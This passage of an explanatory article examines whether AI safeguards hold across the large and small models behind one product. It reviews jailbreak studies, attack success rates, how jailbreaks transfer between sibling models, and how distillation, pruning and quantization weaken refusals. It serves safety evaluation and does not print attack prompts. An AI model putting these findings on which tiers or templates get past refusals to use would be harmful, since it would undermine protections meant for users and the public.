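# Whether AI safeguards carry over between large and small models in tiered and mixture-of-experts serving

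## Several models behind one product name

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a request. Developers usually release these models in families, with a flagship that is the most capable and the most expensive to run, and smaller versions that are faster and cheaper. Many AI products use several of these models under one name. A tier is one of the models that can answer within a product, together with its settings and its protections against misuse. Which tier answers may depend on the request, the user's subscription, or how much the user has already asked that week. Developers usually test the flagship most heavily, so tiered serving raises the question of whether the protections they built and measured there still hold when a cheaper model answers.

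Providers put several models behind one product name mainly to save money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) calculated that a small business running its customer service on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would pay about $21,200 a month for 360,000 questions. Prices across the twelve commercial models it compared differed by up to a factor of a hundred. Prices also vary widely within one family. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) listed Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at $75 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the smaller Haiku at $1.25. A small model handles routine questions well enough, so a provider that sends everything to its flagship pays much more for little benefit. A secondary reason is flexibility. A provider with several models can replace one without disturbing the rest, and can keep using an older model for questions whose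 answers have not changed, as people in the field told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions (gpt-5-main), a slower model that reasons at length before answering (gpt-5-thinking), and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including how often people switched models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over.

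Goldman found that many users took GPT-5 for a single model trained from scratch. Users had previously picked a model from a menu, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess", and the launch replaced the menu with one name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told customers that they no longer needed to choose the "right" model. The company had disclosed that the product used several models, and the programmer Simon Willison described GPT-5 in ChatGPT at the time as a "weird hybrid that switches between different models", but people who opened the app just saw "GPT-5". Users soon posted examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing, but outsiders could not tell how many of the bad answers came from the router's choices and how many from the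 models themselves.

OpenAI has since changed the router's role several times. Within days, it added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings that let users bypass the router, iAfrica reported. In December 2025, it stopped routing harder questions to a reasoning model for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By default, those users got GPT-5.2 Instant, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* described as the fastest and cheapest model in its series.

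One name still covers several models. According to the October 7 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), paying subscribers get GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, and the "Pro" reasoning option runs on GPT-6 Astra. The menu shows "GPT-6" without the word "Sol", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro is automatically moved to a GPT-5.6 model. Much of the model selection that the router did in 2025 therefore now depends on the user's subscription. This matters for safeguards because any weakness specific to the cheaper model affects the same group of people on nearly everything they ask.

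### Four ways of dividing the work

Suppose a school technician pastes in the chemistry storeroom's inventory and asks which bottles should not be stored next to each other. The request is harmless, moderately difficult, and full of words that might trigger a safety filter. Four serving arrangements would each handle it differently.

**A router** reads the request and sends it to only one model, before any model has generated text. It might choose the flagship because the inventory is long, or the small model because the question about storage looks routine.

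Ong and colleagues give the standard rule for a router with two models, one strong and one weak. For each request q the router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and compares it with a threshold α between 0 and 1:

- if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, use the strong model;
- if P(strong wins | q) < α, use the weak model.

If the estimate for the technician's question is 0.6, the strong model answers when α is 0.5 and the weak one answers when α is 0.7. Raising α saves money and lowers average quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes choosing α as choosing what fraction of requests the strong model gets.

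The estimate has to come from somewhere. Ong and colleagues trained theirs mainly on about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, and added comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. They then measured how much of the quality gap between the two models a router recovers:

(router's average score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

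A router scores 0 if it does no better than the weak model alone and 1 if it matches the strong one. In the paper's example, which routes between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B, about 37% of calls had to go to GPT-4 to close half the performance gap between the two models. The routing rule does not measure harm. Preference votes may reflect safety to some degree, since a voter can mark down a dangerous answer, but the router's task is to predict which answer people will like better. Unless the designer adds a separate check, nothing ensures that the chosen model is also the one more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

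In **a cascade**, the small model answers the technician first, a scoring program estimates whether the answer is reliable, and the question goes to a larger model only if the score is low. Chen and colleagues built a cascade of three models to predict from news headlines whether the price of gold would rise or fall. It accepted the answer of the cheapest model, GPT-J, if the score exceeded 0.96. Otherwise it asked J1-L and accepted that answer if the score exceeded 0.37. If neither answer scored high enough, it called GPT-4. On this task the cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

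The scorer is the cascade's weak point. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) shows that some confidence scores mostly reflect how hard a question is for every model, so the cascade escalates some questions that the larger model also gets wrong. Because the scorer estimates correctness, a fluent and accurate reply to a dangerous request would not by itself trigger escalation.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) argues that routing works best when the quality of a model's answer can be predicted from the request, and cascading works best when quality is easier to judge from the answer itself. The paper presents a method that combines the two. Real products also combine them, according to Moslem and Kelleher's survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

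**A fallback**, in the sense used here, is a response to a safety block. The technician's question goes to the flagship, a classifier takes the list of oxidisers and acids for an attempt to make something dangerous, and the system passes the request to a different model instead of simply refusing. Anthropic runs a system of this kind. The selection is unlike that of a router or a cascade, since the second model receives exactly the requests that a safety check has found suspicious, including the false alarms. (OpenAI's help pages also use "fallback" for the switch to another model at a usage limit, which has nothing to do with safety.)

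**Subtask delegation** happens inside an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. The flagship plans how to answer the technician's request and hands parts of the work to cheaper models. One might look up the safety data sheet of each chemical and another sort the results into a table. The flagship then writes the answer, so the user sees one reply that several models contributed to. A small model receives only its piece of the job, without the purpose behind it, and it may be the one that reads web pages containing hidden hostile instructions. Delegation can also be combined with a cascade. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) describes an agent that tries a step on a cheap model and calls GPT-4 if the cheap one keeps producing the wrong format or repeating the same action.

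A mixture of experts differs from a group of models behind a router, although the two share some terms. It is a single model with many sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each token through only a few of them, so different words in a sentence can take different paths. The developer trains the gate and the experts together. A router, as this section uses the term, is separate from the models it chooses among. Those models can come from different companies, and replacing one changes which system answers. A router can also choose a model that is itself a mixture of experts, such as Mixtral-8x7B, the weak model in the experiments of Ong and colleagues.

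### Two layers of protection

Developers protect a model in two main ways. The first is safety training, which changes how the model behaves. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking and its mini version to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, usable instructions on research that could be used for either medicine or an attack. It also trained the GPT-5 models to answer ambiguous requests as helpfully as they safely can, often at a general level, instead of either answering in full or refusing outright. OpenAI calls this safe completion. The protection from safety training is part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which differ from one model to another.

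The second layer is the guardrail classifier, a separate system that inspects requests or answers and can block them. A product can have one on some tiers but not others. For biology, OpenAI used two classifiers in sequence. A fast one decided whether a conversation concerned biology, and if it did, a slower reasoning model judged whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI applied the pair to all traffic of gpt-5-thinking, including its pro setting, and of gpt-5-thinking-mini. It did not list gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT, presumably because it saw less danger in what that model could do.

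The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that produce a harmful answer. Many of these prompts are jailbreaks, written to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. On Gray Swan's public testing platform, volunteers and professionals made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons from gpt-5-thinking. They submitted 277 successes, a rate of 0.98%. OpenAI then reviewed 60 examples and concluded that its output monitor would have stopped 58; the other two were grading errors. The success rate was therefore near 1% with one set of defences and would be close to zero with a fuller set, so a comparison between tiers is fair only if both have the same defences switched on.

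The second measure is over-refusal, which is how often a system turns away a harmless request such as the technician's. It is needed because a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Reducing one tends to increase the other. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content (its recall), but only about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous (its precision). OpenAI accepted that this would sometimes block safe uses. The precision figure shows that a monitor set to miss little can also flag a lot of harmless content, but it is not an over-refusal rate, because ordinary traffic contains far more harmless biology than a test set of hard cases.

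### What "transfer" can mean

The question "do safeguards transfer to the smaller model?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question about safety training is whether the smaller model behaves as safely as the larger, which can be tested by giving both the same prompts. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 are mixed. Under known jailbreaks about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking answered safely 99.5% of the time and the faster gpt-5-main 93.4%, so gpt-5-main failed about thirteen times as often. On hard biology prompts, gpt-5-thinking-mini did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking, at 93.6% against 92.1%. The models in the first comparison also differ in whether they reason before answering, so it does not isolate the effect of size, and the second gap is small enough to be noise. A cheaper tier may well be less safe, but these figures do not establish that as a general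 rule.

The same classifier may not work as well on the smaller model. OpenAI took its biology monitors from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not retest them for gpt-5-thinking or its mini version. Reusing them is reasonable in that the monitors read text, and dangerous instructions look much alike whichever model writes them. But a small model may phrase things differently or garble them, so a monitor that performed well on one model's answers may miss more of another's. The case for reuse is even weaker for an activation classifier, which reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text, because those states differ from model to model.

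The last question is whether test results for a large model also apply to a small one. OpenAI treated results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro and did not repeat the tests. That seems defensible because pro is the same model with more computation at the time of answering, though extra computation could in principle change behaviour too. OpenAI ran its standard safety tests separately on the smaller models. In the attack campaigns by outsiders, however, Gray Swan's participants attacked gpt-5-thinking, so their 0.98% result is evidence about that model, not the smaller ones.

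Whether small models are less safe than their flagships is a separate question from how well a flagship's test results predict their safety. If small models always failed exactly twice as often, developers could calculate their failure rate from the flagship's. But if small models were just as safe on average and varied widely from one family to the next, developers could infer little about a particular small model from its flagship's score, and would have to test each tier that can answer.

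## Comparisons of larger and smaller models from the same family

Two models in one family can differ in how often they fail and in which prompts they fail on. Suppose a flagship model and a smaller one are tested on the same 100 prompts, and each gives harmful answers to 10 of them. If both fail on the same 10, testing the flagship also finds the smaller model's failures. If they have no failures in common, 20 prompts get a harmful answer from one model or the other, and testing only the flagship misses half of them. Most comparisons of models by size report only the attack success rate, which is 10% for each model in both cases.

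### Failure rates in twelve models

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, compared twelve models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, the weights set during training. The study centers on two families of open models, which anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 7B and 72B (where "7B" means seven billion parameters), and Meta's Llama at 1B, 3B and 70B. Each model got 400 plain harmful requests, 80 in each of five categories: cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and material related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then got the same 400 requests inside published jailbreak templates. An automated judge decided whether each reply complied with the request. Every model got the same requests in both forms, so differences between models cannot be explained by some getting easier prompts.

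Pal reports these results. The agreement column shows how closely the judge matched a human reviewer, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Size | Plain requests answered | Answered inside jailbreak templates | Incoherent replies to templates | Judge–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 0.83 |
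| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 21.6% | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% | 0.85 |
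| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B (MoE) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (MoE) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 0.8% | 0.90 |

In both open families, the rate falls steeply as the models get larger, but the Qwen comparison spans a factor of 144 in size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro more closely resemble two tiers of a commercial product because they belong to one generation, Google hosts both, and the study accessed them the same way. Their rates differ by four points. With 400 prompts, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 10.4% to 17.1% for Flash and from 6.9% to 12.7% for Pro. On plain requests, Flash failed about eight times and Pro about seven.

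Two models do not fit the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, at 3.8B, failed less than half as often as the 3B Llama, and Mixtral-8x7B failed more than twice as often as the 70B Llama. Pal concludes that parameter count is not a reliable sign of safety.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of harm. Qwen2.5-7B answered 76% of the fraud requests inside templates but only 25% of those about weapons of mass destruction. Ten of the twelve models answered both cybercrime and fraud requests more often than misinformation or weapons requests. Each category has only 80 prompts, so each of these figures could be off by as much as 11 points. The pattern still matters for tiered products, because a cheaper tier could do well on a test about biological weapons, like the outside attack campaign on GPT-5 described earlier, and still be weak on fraud.

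### Comparing odds instead of percentages

Jailbreak templates weaken small models much more than large ones when the effect is measured in percentage points. They raised the failure rate by 59.0 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 10.8 for Qwen2.5-72B. As a ratio, the large model's increase was slightly greater, at sevenfold compared with sixfold for the small model. Both measures depend heavily on the starting rate. A model that already fails 12% of the time cannot fail ten times as often, and a model that fails 2% of the time can double its rate by adding only 2 points.

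Pal therefore compares log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The shift for a model is its log-odds of failure with templates minus its log-odds without them. For Qwen2.5-72B, which went from 1.8% to 12.6%:

- plain requests: 0.018 / 0.982 = 0.0183, and ln(0.0183) = −4.00;
- jailbreak templates: 0.126 / 0.874 = 0.144, and ln(0.144) = −1.94;
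- shift: −1.94 − (−4.00) = 2.06.

The templates raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by 2.06 for the largest Qwen model, which multiplies the odds by about 7.9. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the increase was 2.90, which multiplies the odds by 18. The increases for all twelve models fell between 1.7 and 2.9. If the templates had multiplied the smallest Qwen model's odds by only 7.9, its rate of harmful answers would still have risen from 11.8% to about 51%. Most of the gap between the two models under attack therefore comes from the gap before the attack.

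The twelve models ranked almost the same on the plain test as on the jailbreak test (a rank correlation of 0.96), so a developer could run the cheap plain test to see which tier is much weaker. However, the plain test would badly understate how often that tier fails under attack, and it cannot separate similar models from the same family. Gemini Flash and Pro, for example, differed by only one failure (eight against seven), which is too little to rank them.

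### How much of the gap is measurement error

The judge was least reliable on the weakest models. One person re-checked about 80 replies from each model, and agreement with the judge fell from 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across all twelve models, agreement tended to be lower where attack success was higher (a correlation of −0.96), probably because small models often produce muddled text. Nearly a third of the smallest model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, and a judge can easily mistake a confused reply with a few alarming phrases for real help.

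As a worst case, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success, and subtracted them all. The Qwen rates become 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%, and the Llama rates 40.9%, 36.4% and 15.3%. The gap between small and large models is still large, but the Qwen models at 0.5B and 7B now have nearly the same rate, and nearly all the remaining difference is between the 7B and 72B models.

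The serving configuration also changed between the small and large models. The study ran most models below 8B on a free Google machine at 4-bit precision (a form of quantization, which stores weights less exactly to save memory), and it reached the 70B and 72B models through a hosting service that may have added filters. The rules for choosing each word also differed from model to model. Earlier work that Pal cites found that 4-bit storage usually changes refusals only mildly, so precision alone probably did not produce a gap of more than 20 points. The study did not run the same model both ways, which would show how much of the gap came from the serving configuration.

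False alarms are a problem when rates are low. A plain-request rate of 1.8% is about seven replies out of 400, and a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 55 would produce that number even if every reply were safe. When Pal recalculated the log-odds shifts assuming a 1% false-alarm rate, the difference between the average small model and the average large one fell from 0.33 to 0.03. It is therefore still unclear whether templates do disproportionate damage to small models.

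Under jailbreak templates, the internal states for refusing and complying stayed clearly separate in Phi-3.5-mini but nearly merged in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which suggests a possible mechanism. Phi-3.5-mini is almost eight times the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the models also come from different companies, so this comparison cannot show that size is the cause.

The study was also done by a single independent author at a hackathon, its Llama comparison mixes two generations, and some of its published intervals do not match a sample of 400 replies. It is fairly good evidence that very small open models are much easier to jailbreak with known templates than very large ones, but much weaker evidence about two neighbouring tiers from the same provider.

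### Studies that find no size effect

Mazeika and colleagues reported a conflicting result in 2024 when they published HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They tested model families ranging from 7B to 70B parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a family. They thought that training data and procedure mattered more. The models they tested are now old, but the disagreement still needs an explanation.

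One explanation Pal offers is that HarmBench included almost no models as small as 0.5B to 3B. That can be only part of the explanation, because the Qwen rate fell from 51.2% to 12.6% between 7B and 72B, a range in which HarmBench found no such decline. The kind of attack may matter more. The newer study used fixed, published templates, which developers of later models could have included in safety training, while HarmBench also used attacks that adapt to the model. In another experiment that Pal cites, on small models distilled from DeepSeek's, one automated attack succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5B and 55% at 32B. A large model could well be better than a small one at refusing familiar attacks but no better, or even worse, at resisting an attack built for it.

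Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at Huawei ran a much larger comparison in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, testing 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3B to 235B parameters. They drew about 22,000 prompts from five public test sets, which together include 56 jailbreak techniques, and made 4.6 million calls to the models. A separate safety model judged each reply nine times, and the majority verdict stood. For models that reason before answering, a reply counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content.

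Li and colleagues found no general relation between size and safety. Larger models were safer than smaller ones in Google's Gemma family, but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest of all 32 models, and GPT-OSS-120B ranked third. According to Li and colleagues, reasoning ability and training matter more than scale or architecture.

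The ranking uses each model's worst result across several attack settings, so weakness to one unusual attack can decide a model's place. Some of these settings require access that an ordinary chat user does not have. The evidence within families is also thin, because Gemma and GPT-OSS contribute only two models each, which allows one comparison per family. The study is strong evidence against a universal rule that larger siblings are safer, but it does not establish that smaller siblings are always safer.

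Some of its more detailed figures are more useful for tiered products. The team tested several models with reasoning switched off and on. On SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that models ought to refuse, the unsafe rates without the study's additional attacks were:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 21.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 15.43% |
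| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 12.31% |

The 32B Qwen3 model was slightly safer than the 8B model with reasoning off, but clearly less safe with reasoning on. Part of the increase comes from counting harmful reasoning that the user might never see, but even counting only final answers, the 32B model was unsafe 13.30% of the time, nearly double its rate with reasoning off. Which model is safer therefore depends on a setting that the provider can change without replacing either one. The table also fits poorly with the general claim that reasoning makes models safer. Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped consistently against one severe class of attack, and that its effect on other prompts varied from model to model.

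Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is a common way to make a cheaper model, and it can weaken safety without any change in size. DeepSeek took existing models, including the 70B Llama 3.1, and trained them on reasoning produced by its much larger R1. Under one attack setting, the Llama model's unsafe rate on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Its parameter count did not change, so the training made the difference. Li and colleagues describe a systematic loss of safety in distilled models, but their results are more mixed. Two of the distilled models resisted the same attack better than before, and two others showed almost no improvement. Li and colleagues argue that developers should make safety an explicit goal of distillation instead of expecting it to come with the new skill.

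### Empty replies that pass for refusals

Comparisons of small models have another weakness, which is that a model can score well by not answering at all. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested ten open models of 1B to 7B parameters with 94 prompts, most of which tried to override a model's instructions or talk it out of its restrictions. On the face of it the results show a dramatic effect of size in four families:

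| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 71.3% (1.7B) | 0% (4B) |
| Gemma 3 | 62.8% (1B) | 0% (4B) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.0% (1.5B) | 0% (7B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 30.9% (1B) | 0% (3B) |

Six models in the study failed on none of the 94 prompts, but two of them, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, frequently returned empty replies, which the scoring rules counted as safe. Jaiswal and colleagues discuss these empty replies as a separate, hidden failure mode. They think a safety mechanism probably stops the model before it writes anything, but they do not demonstrate this, and a crash, a time limit or a formatting error would look the same in the data.

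A second test used 73 longer jailbreak prompts. Qwen3 4B is listed with no completed replies, 12 timeouts, no harmful answers and no safe ones, which leaves 61 prompts without any recorded outcome. Its count of zero harmful answers therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. The test also reversed the order of the two Llama models. The 3B model, which had failed on none of the earlier 94 prompts, gave harmful answers to 36 of the 52 it completed in this test, compared with 7 of 42 for the 1B model.

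An empty reply protects the user, but it is an unreliable safeguard because an engineer could unknowingly remove it by raising a time limit or repairing a template. A tiered product may also respond to an empty reply by retrying or calling another model. A fair comparison of models from the same family needs separate counts of harmful answers, refusals, incoherent text, and empty replies.

### Closed models and longer conversations

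Open models of a few billion parameters are quite different from the models most people use. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has an interest in finding weaknesses. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could respond to refusals and try again over several turns. Both tests used the developers' APIs, without the filters and system prompts of a finished product.

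In the clearest comparison within a model family, the smaller models failed on fewer multi-turn attacks than the larger one, contrary to expectation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts. It failed on 24.68% of multi-turn attacks, about twice the rates of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%). In Anthropic's 4.5 generation, larger models failed less often, as expected, with rates of 11.16% for Opus, the largest, 12.97% for Sonnet and 13.53% for Haiku. In the 4.6 generation, however, Opus failed more often than Sonnet, at 16.20% against 13.36%.

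Chance could account for the Claude differences. With 466 attacks and a rate of 12%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and the true margin is wider because the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, but the cause is unclear. Perhaps OpenAI trained the smaller models differently, or less capable models cannot follow a long attack well enough to produce anything useful to the attacker. Cisco used its own pipeline to judge which attacks succeeded and does not report how well those judgements match human ones, so outsiders cannot check whether the pipeline made more errors on the small models, as the judge did in Pal's study.

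Results on single prompts were a poor guide to results in conversation. The failure rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% on single prompts to 73.35% in multi-turn attacks. The rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, 7.89%. A provider could therefore find its tiers equally safe in one test and far apart in the other. The Nova figures do not show that persistence makes a model safer, however, because one test counts prompts and the other counts attacks. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would include eight of the 15.

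The largest difference between two versions of one model came from reasoning mode rather than size. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 88.30% of multi-turn attacks with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, a change of 44.83 points, which is more than three times the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mini. On single prompts, turning reasoning on lowered the failure rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Users may not be able to tell which mode is answering, and, as described earlier, OpenAI at one point stopped sending free ChatGPT users' harder questions to a reasoning model by default. Reasoning made Grok much safer in this test but made Qwen3-32B less safe in Li and colleagues' tests, so a provider has to measure the effect for each model it serves.

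### Whether siblings fail on the same prompts

Two models can have the same attack success rate but fail on different prompts, so a study needs results for individual prompts to detect this. Pal compared failure rates across the five categories of harm and found that most small models shared a pattern. But with only five numbers per model, a correlation of 0.9 between two models could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99.

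In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to find out whether pretraining or post-training determines which jailbreaks work on a model. Language models first learn to predict text from a huge collection (pretraining), then learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones (post-training).

They started with models from a public project called DataDecide, which had pretrained 1B models on 25 different collections of text. For each collection it had made three models that differed only in a random seed. The seed fixes the weights a model starts from and the order in which it sees the text. The team then gave all 75 models the same safety training, twice each, with the examples in a different order the second time. That produced 150 finished models and three kinds of pair:

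| Pair | What the two models share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | Text collection, pretraining run, safety training | Order of the safety-training examples |
| Same text, separate runs | Text collection, safety training | Pretraining run |
| Different text | Safety training | Text collection and pretraining run |

Next, each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's score on a prompt was the share of its coherent replies that were not refusals. The correlation between two models' scores shows whether the prompts that work best on one also work best on the other. It doesn't depend on how often each model fails overall, so a model that failed exactly half as often as another on every prompt would correlate with it perfectly.

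Twenty replies give only a rough score, so even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1. The team corrected for this by dividing the measured correlation r by √(ρₐρ_b), where each ρ is the reliability of one model's scores, estimated by comparing its odd-numbered replies with its even-numbered ones. If two models had a measured correlation of 0.78 and each had a reliability of 0.96, the corrected correlation would be 0.78 / 0.96, or about 0.81.

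Twins correlated at 0.984 on average, so the order of the safety-training examples hardly mattered. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same text, and 0.779 when the text also differed. Using a new pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation more than five times as much as also changing the text did. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 collections.

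Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed. Tiny differences in how the chips carried out the arithmetic made training diverge, and models built on the original and the repeats correlated at only 0.844. Twins were therefore alike because they shared a particular run, not just a seed.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run of the same text. Exact predictions were less reliable. If a prompt succeeded at least nine times in ten on one model, it did so on the model's twin in 75.0% of cases and on a model from a separate run in 60.9%. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of twin pairs but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. A developer who blocks the template that works best on the flagship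 may therefore well miss the one that works best on a sibling.

Overall failure rates had a different explanation. The text collection accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of safety-training examples for 19%, with wide uncertainty on all three shares. Even so, luck in pretraining evidently affects the rate too. A model's average typically lay 3.4 points from the average for its text collection. Almost every published comparison uses one model of each size, so a four-point gap, like the one between Gemini Flash and Pro, may be a real difference between those two models without being evidence of an effect of size.

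The team repeated the experiment with one text collection at two smaller sizes:

| Size | Twins | Same text, separate runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300M | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1B | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The gap was somewhat narrower at 1B, but three sizes are not enough to show that it keeps shrinking. The gap also persisted when the team used different safety data. The automated judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%, while an audit suggested 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 replies by hand, and twins still agreed more closely than models from separate runs.

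Both models in each pair are the same size, so the experiment did not compare a flagship with its smaller version. It is still fairly natural to extend the results to that case. Unless a developer prunes the large model to make the small one, the two come from separate pretraining runs, and they also differ in size and often in safety training. There is no obvious reason for them to be more alike than two models that differ only in their pretraining run. However, commercial models are far larger than 1B and get much heavier safety training, which could make models in the same family more alike by fixing the same vulnerabilities in each.

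In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5B to 70B parameters. They found that two things help predict whether a prompt that works on one model will work on another: how strongly it works on the first, measured as the average harmfulness of ten replies, and how similarly the two models represent ordinary text.

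The similarity measurement used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, each model's list contained the 100 other prompts whose internal representations in that model were closest to it. The score for two models is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number of distinct prompts on either list. If two lists of 100 share 50 prompts, the score is 50 / 150, or 0.33. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

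No pair of highly similar models had weak carry-over of strong jailbreaks. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong carry-over, so a sibling that differs from the flagship may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks that work on the flagship. Similarity and carry-over were more closely related among models with at least 14B parameters. The main result pools siblings with unrelated models, but Angell and colleagues note that developers often distil the smaller models in a family from a larger one or train them on the same data, and either would tend to make siblings similar.

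Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, not quirks of individual models. Their measurements are compatible with those from the experiment with twins, although the conclusion seems to contradict that experiment. A prompt that works very well on one model usually works on a similar one, and Chang and colleagues also saw this in the 7% drop for the most effective prompts. Runs differ in details such as which template works best or whether a given prompt succeeds nine times in ten. A provider can therefore reasonably assume that strong jailbreaks found on its flagship threaten the cheaper tiers, and should try them there first. Finding the smaller model's own weaknesses still takes a search on that model, because it may comply with prompts that the flagship refuses.

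## Experiments on distilling, pruning and quantizing safety-trained models

Models in the same family usually differ in size, data and safety training, so a difference in safety behavior between two of them has many possible causes. Researchers can narrow these down by distilling, pruning or quantizing one safety-trained model and comparing the result with the original.

Developers have three main ways of making a model cheaper to run, and each can weaken its refusals. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). If the training examples include few harmful requests, the student has few refusals to imitate, and it may also lose refusals it had already learned. In pruning, the developer deletes weights or whole layers that seem to contribute little, and the model refuses less if its refusals depended on them. In quantization, the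 developer rounds the weights to a coarser scale; at 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Together, the small rounding errors can lead the model to answer a request that it previously only just refused.

### Distillation on harmless data

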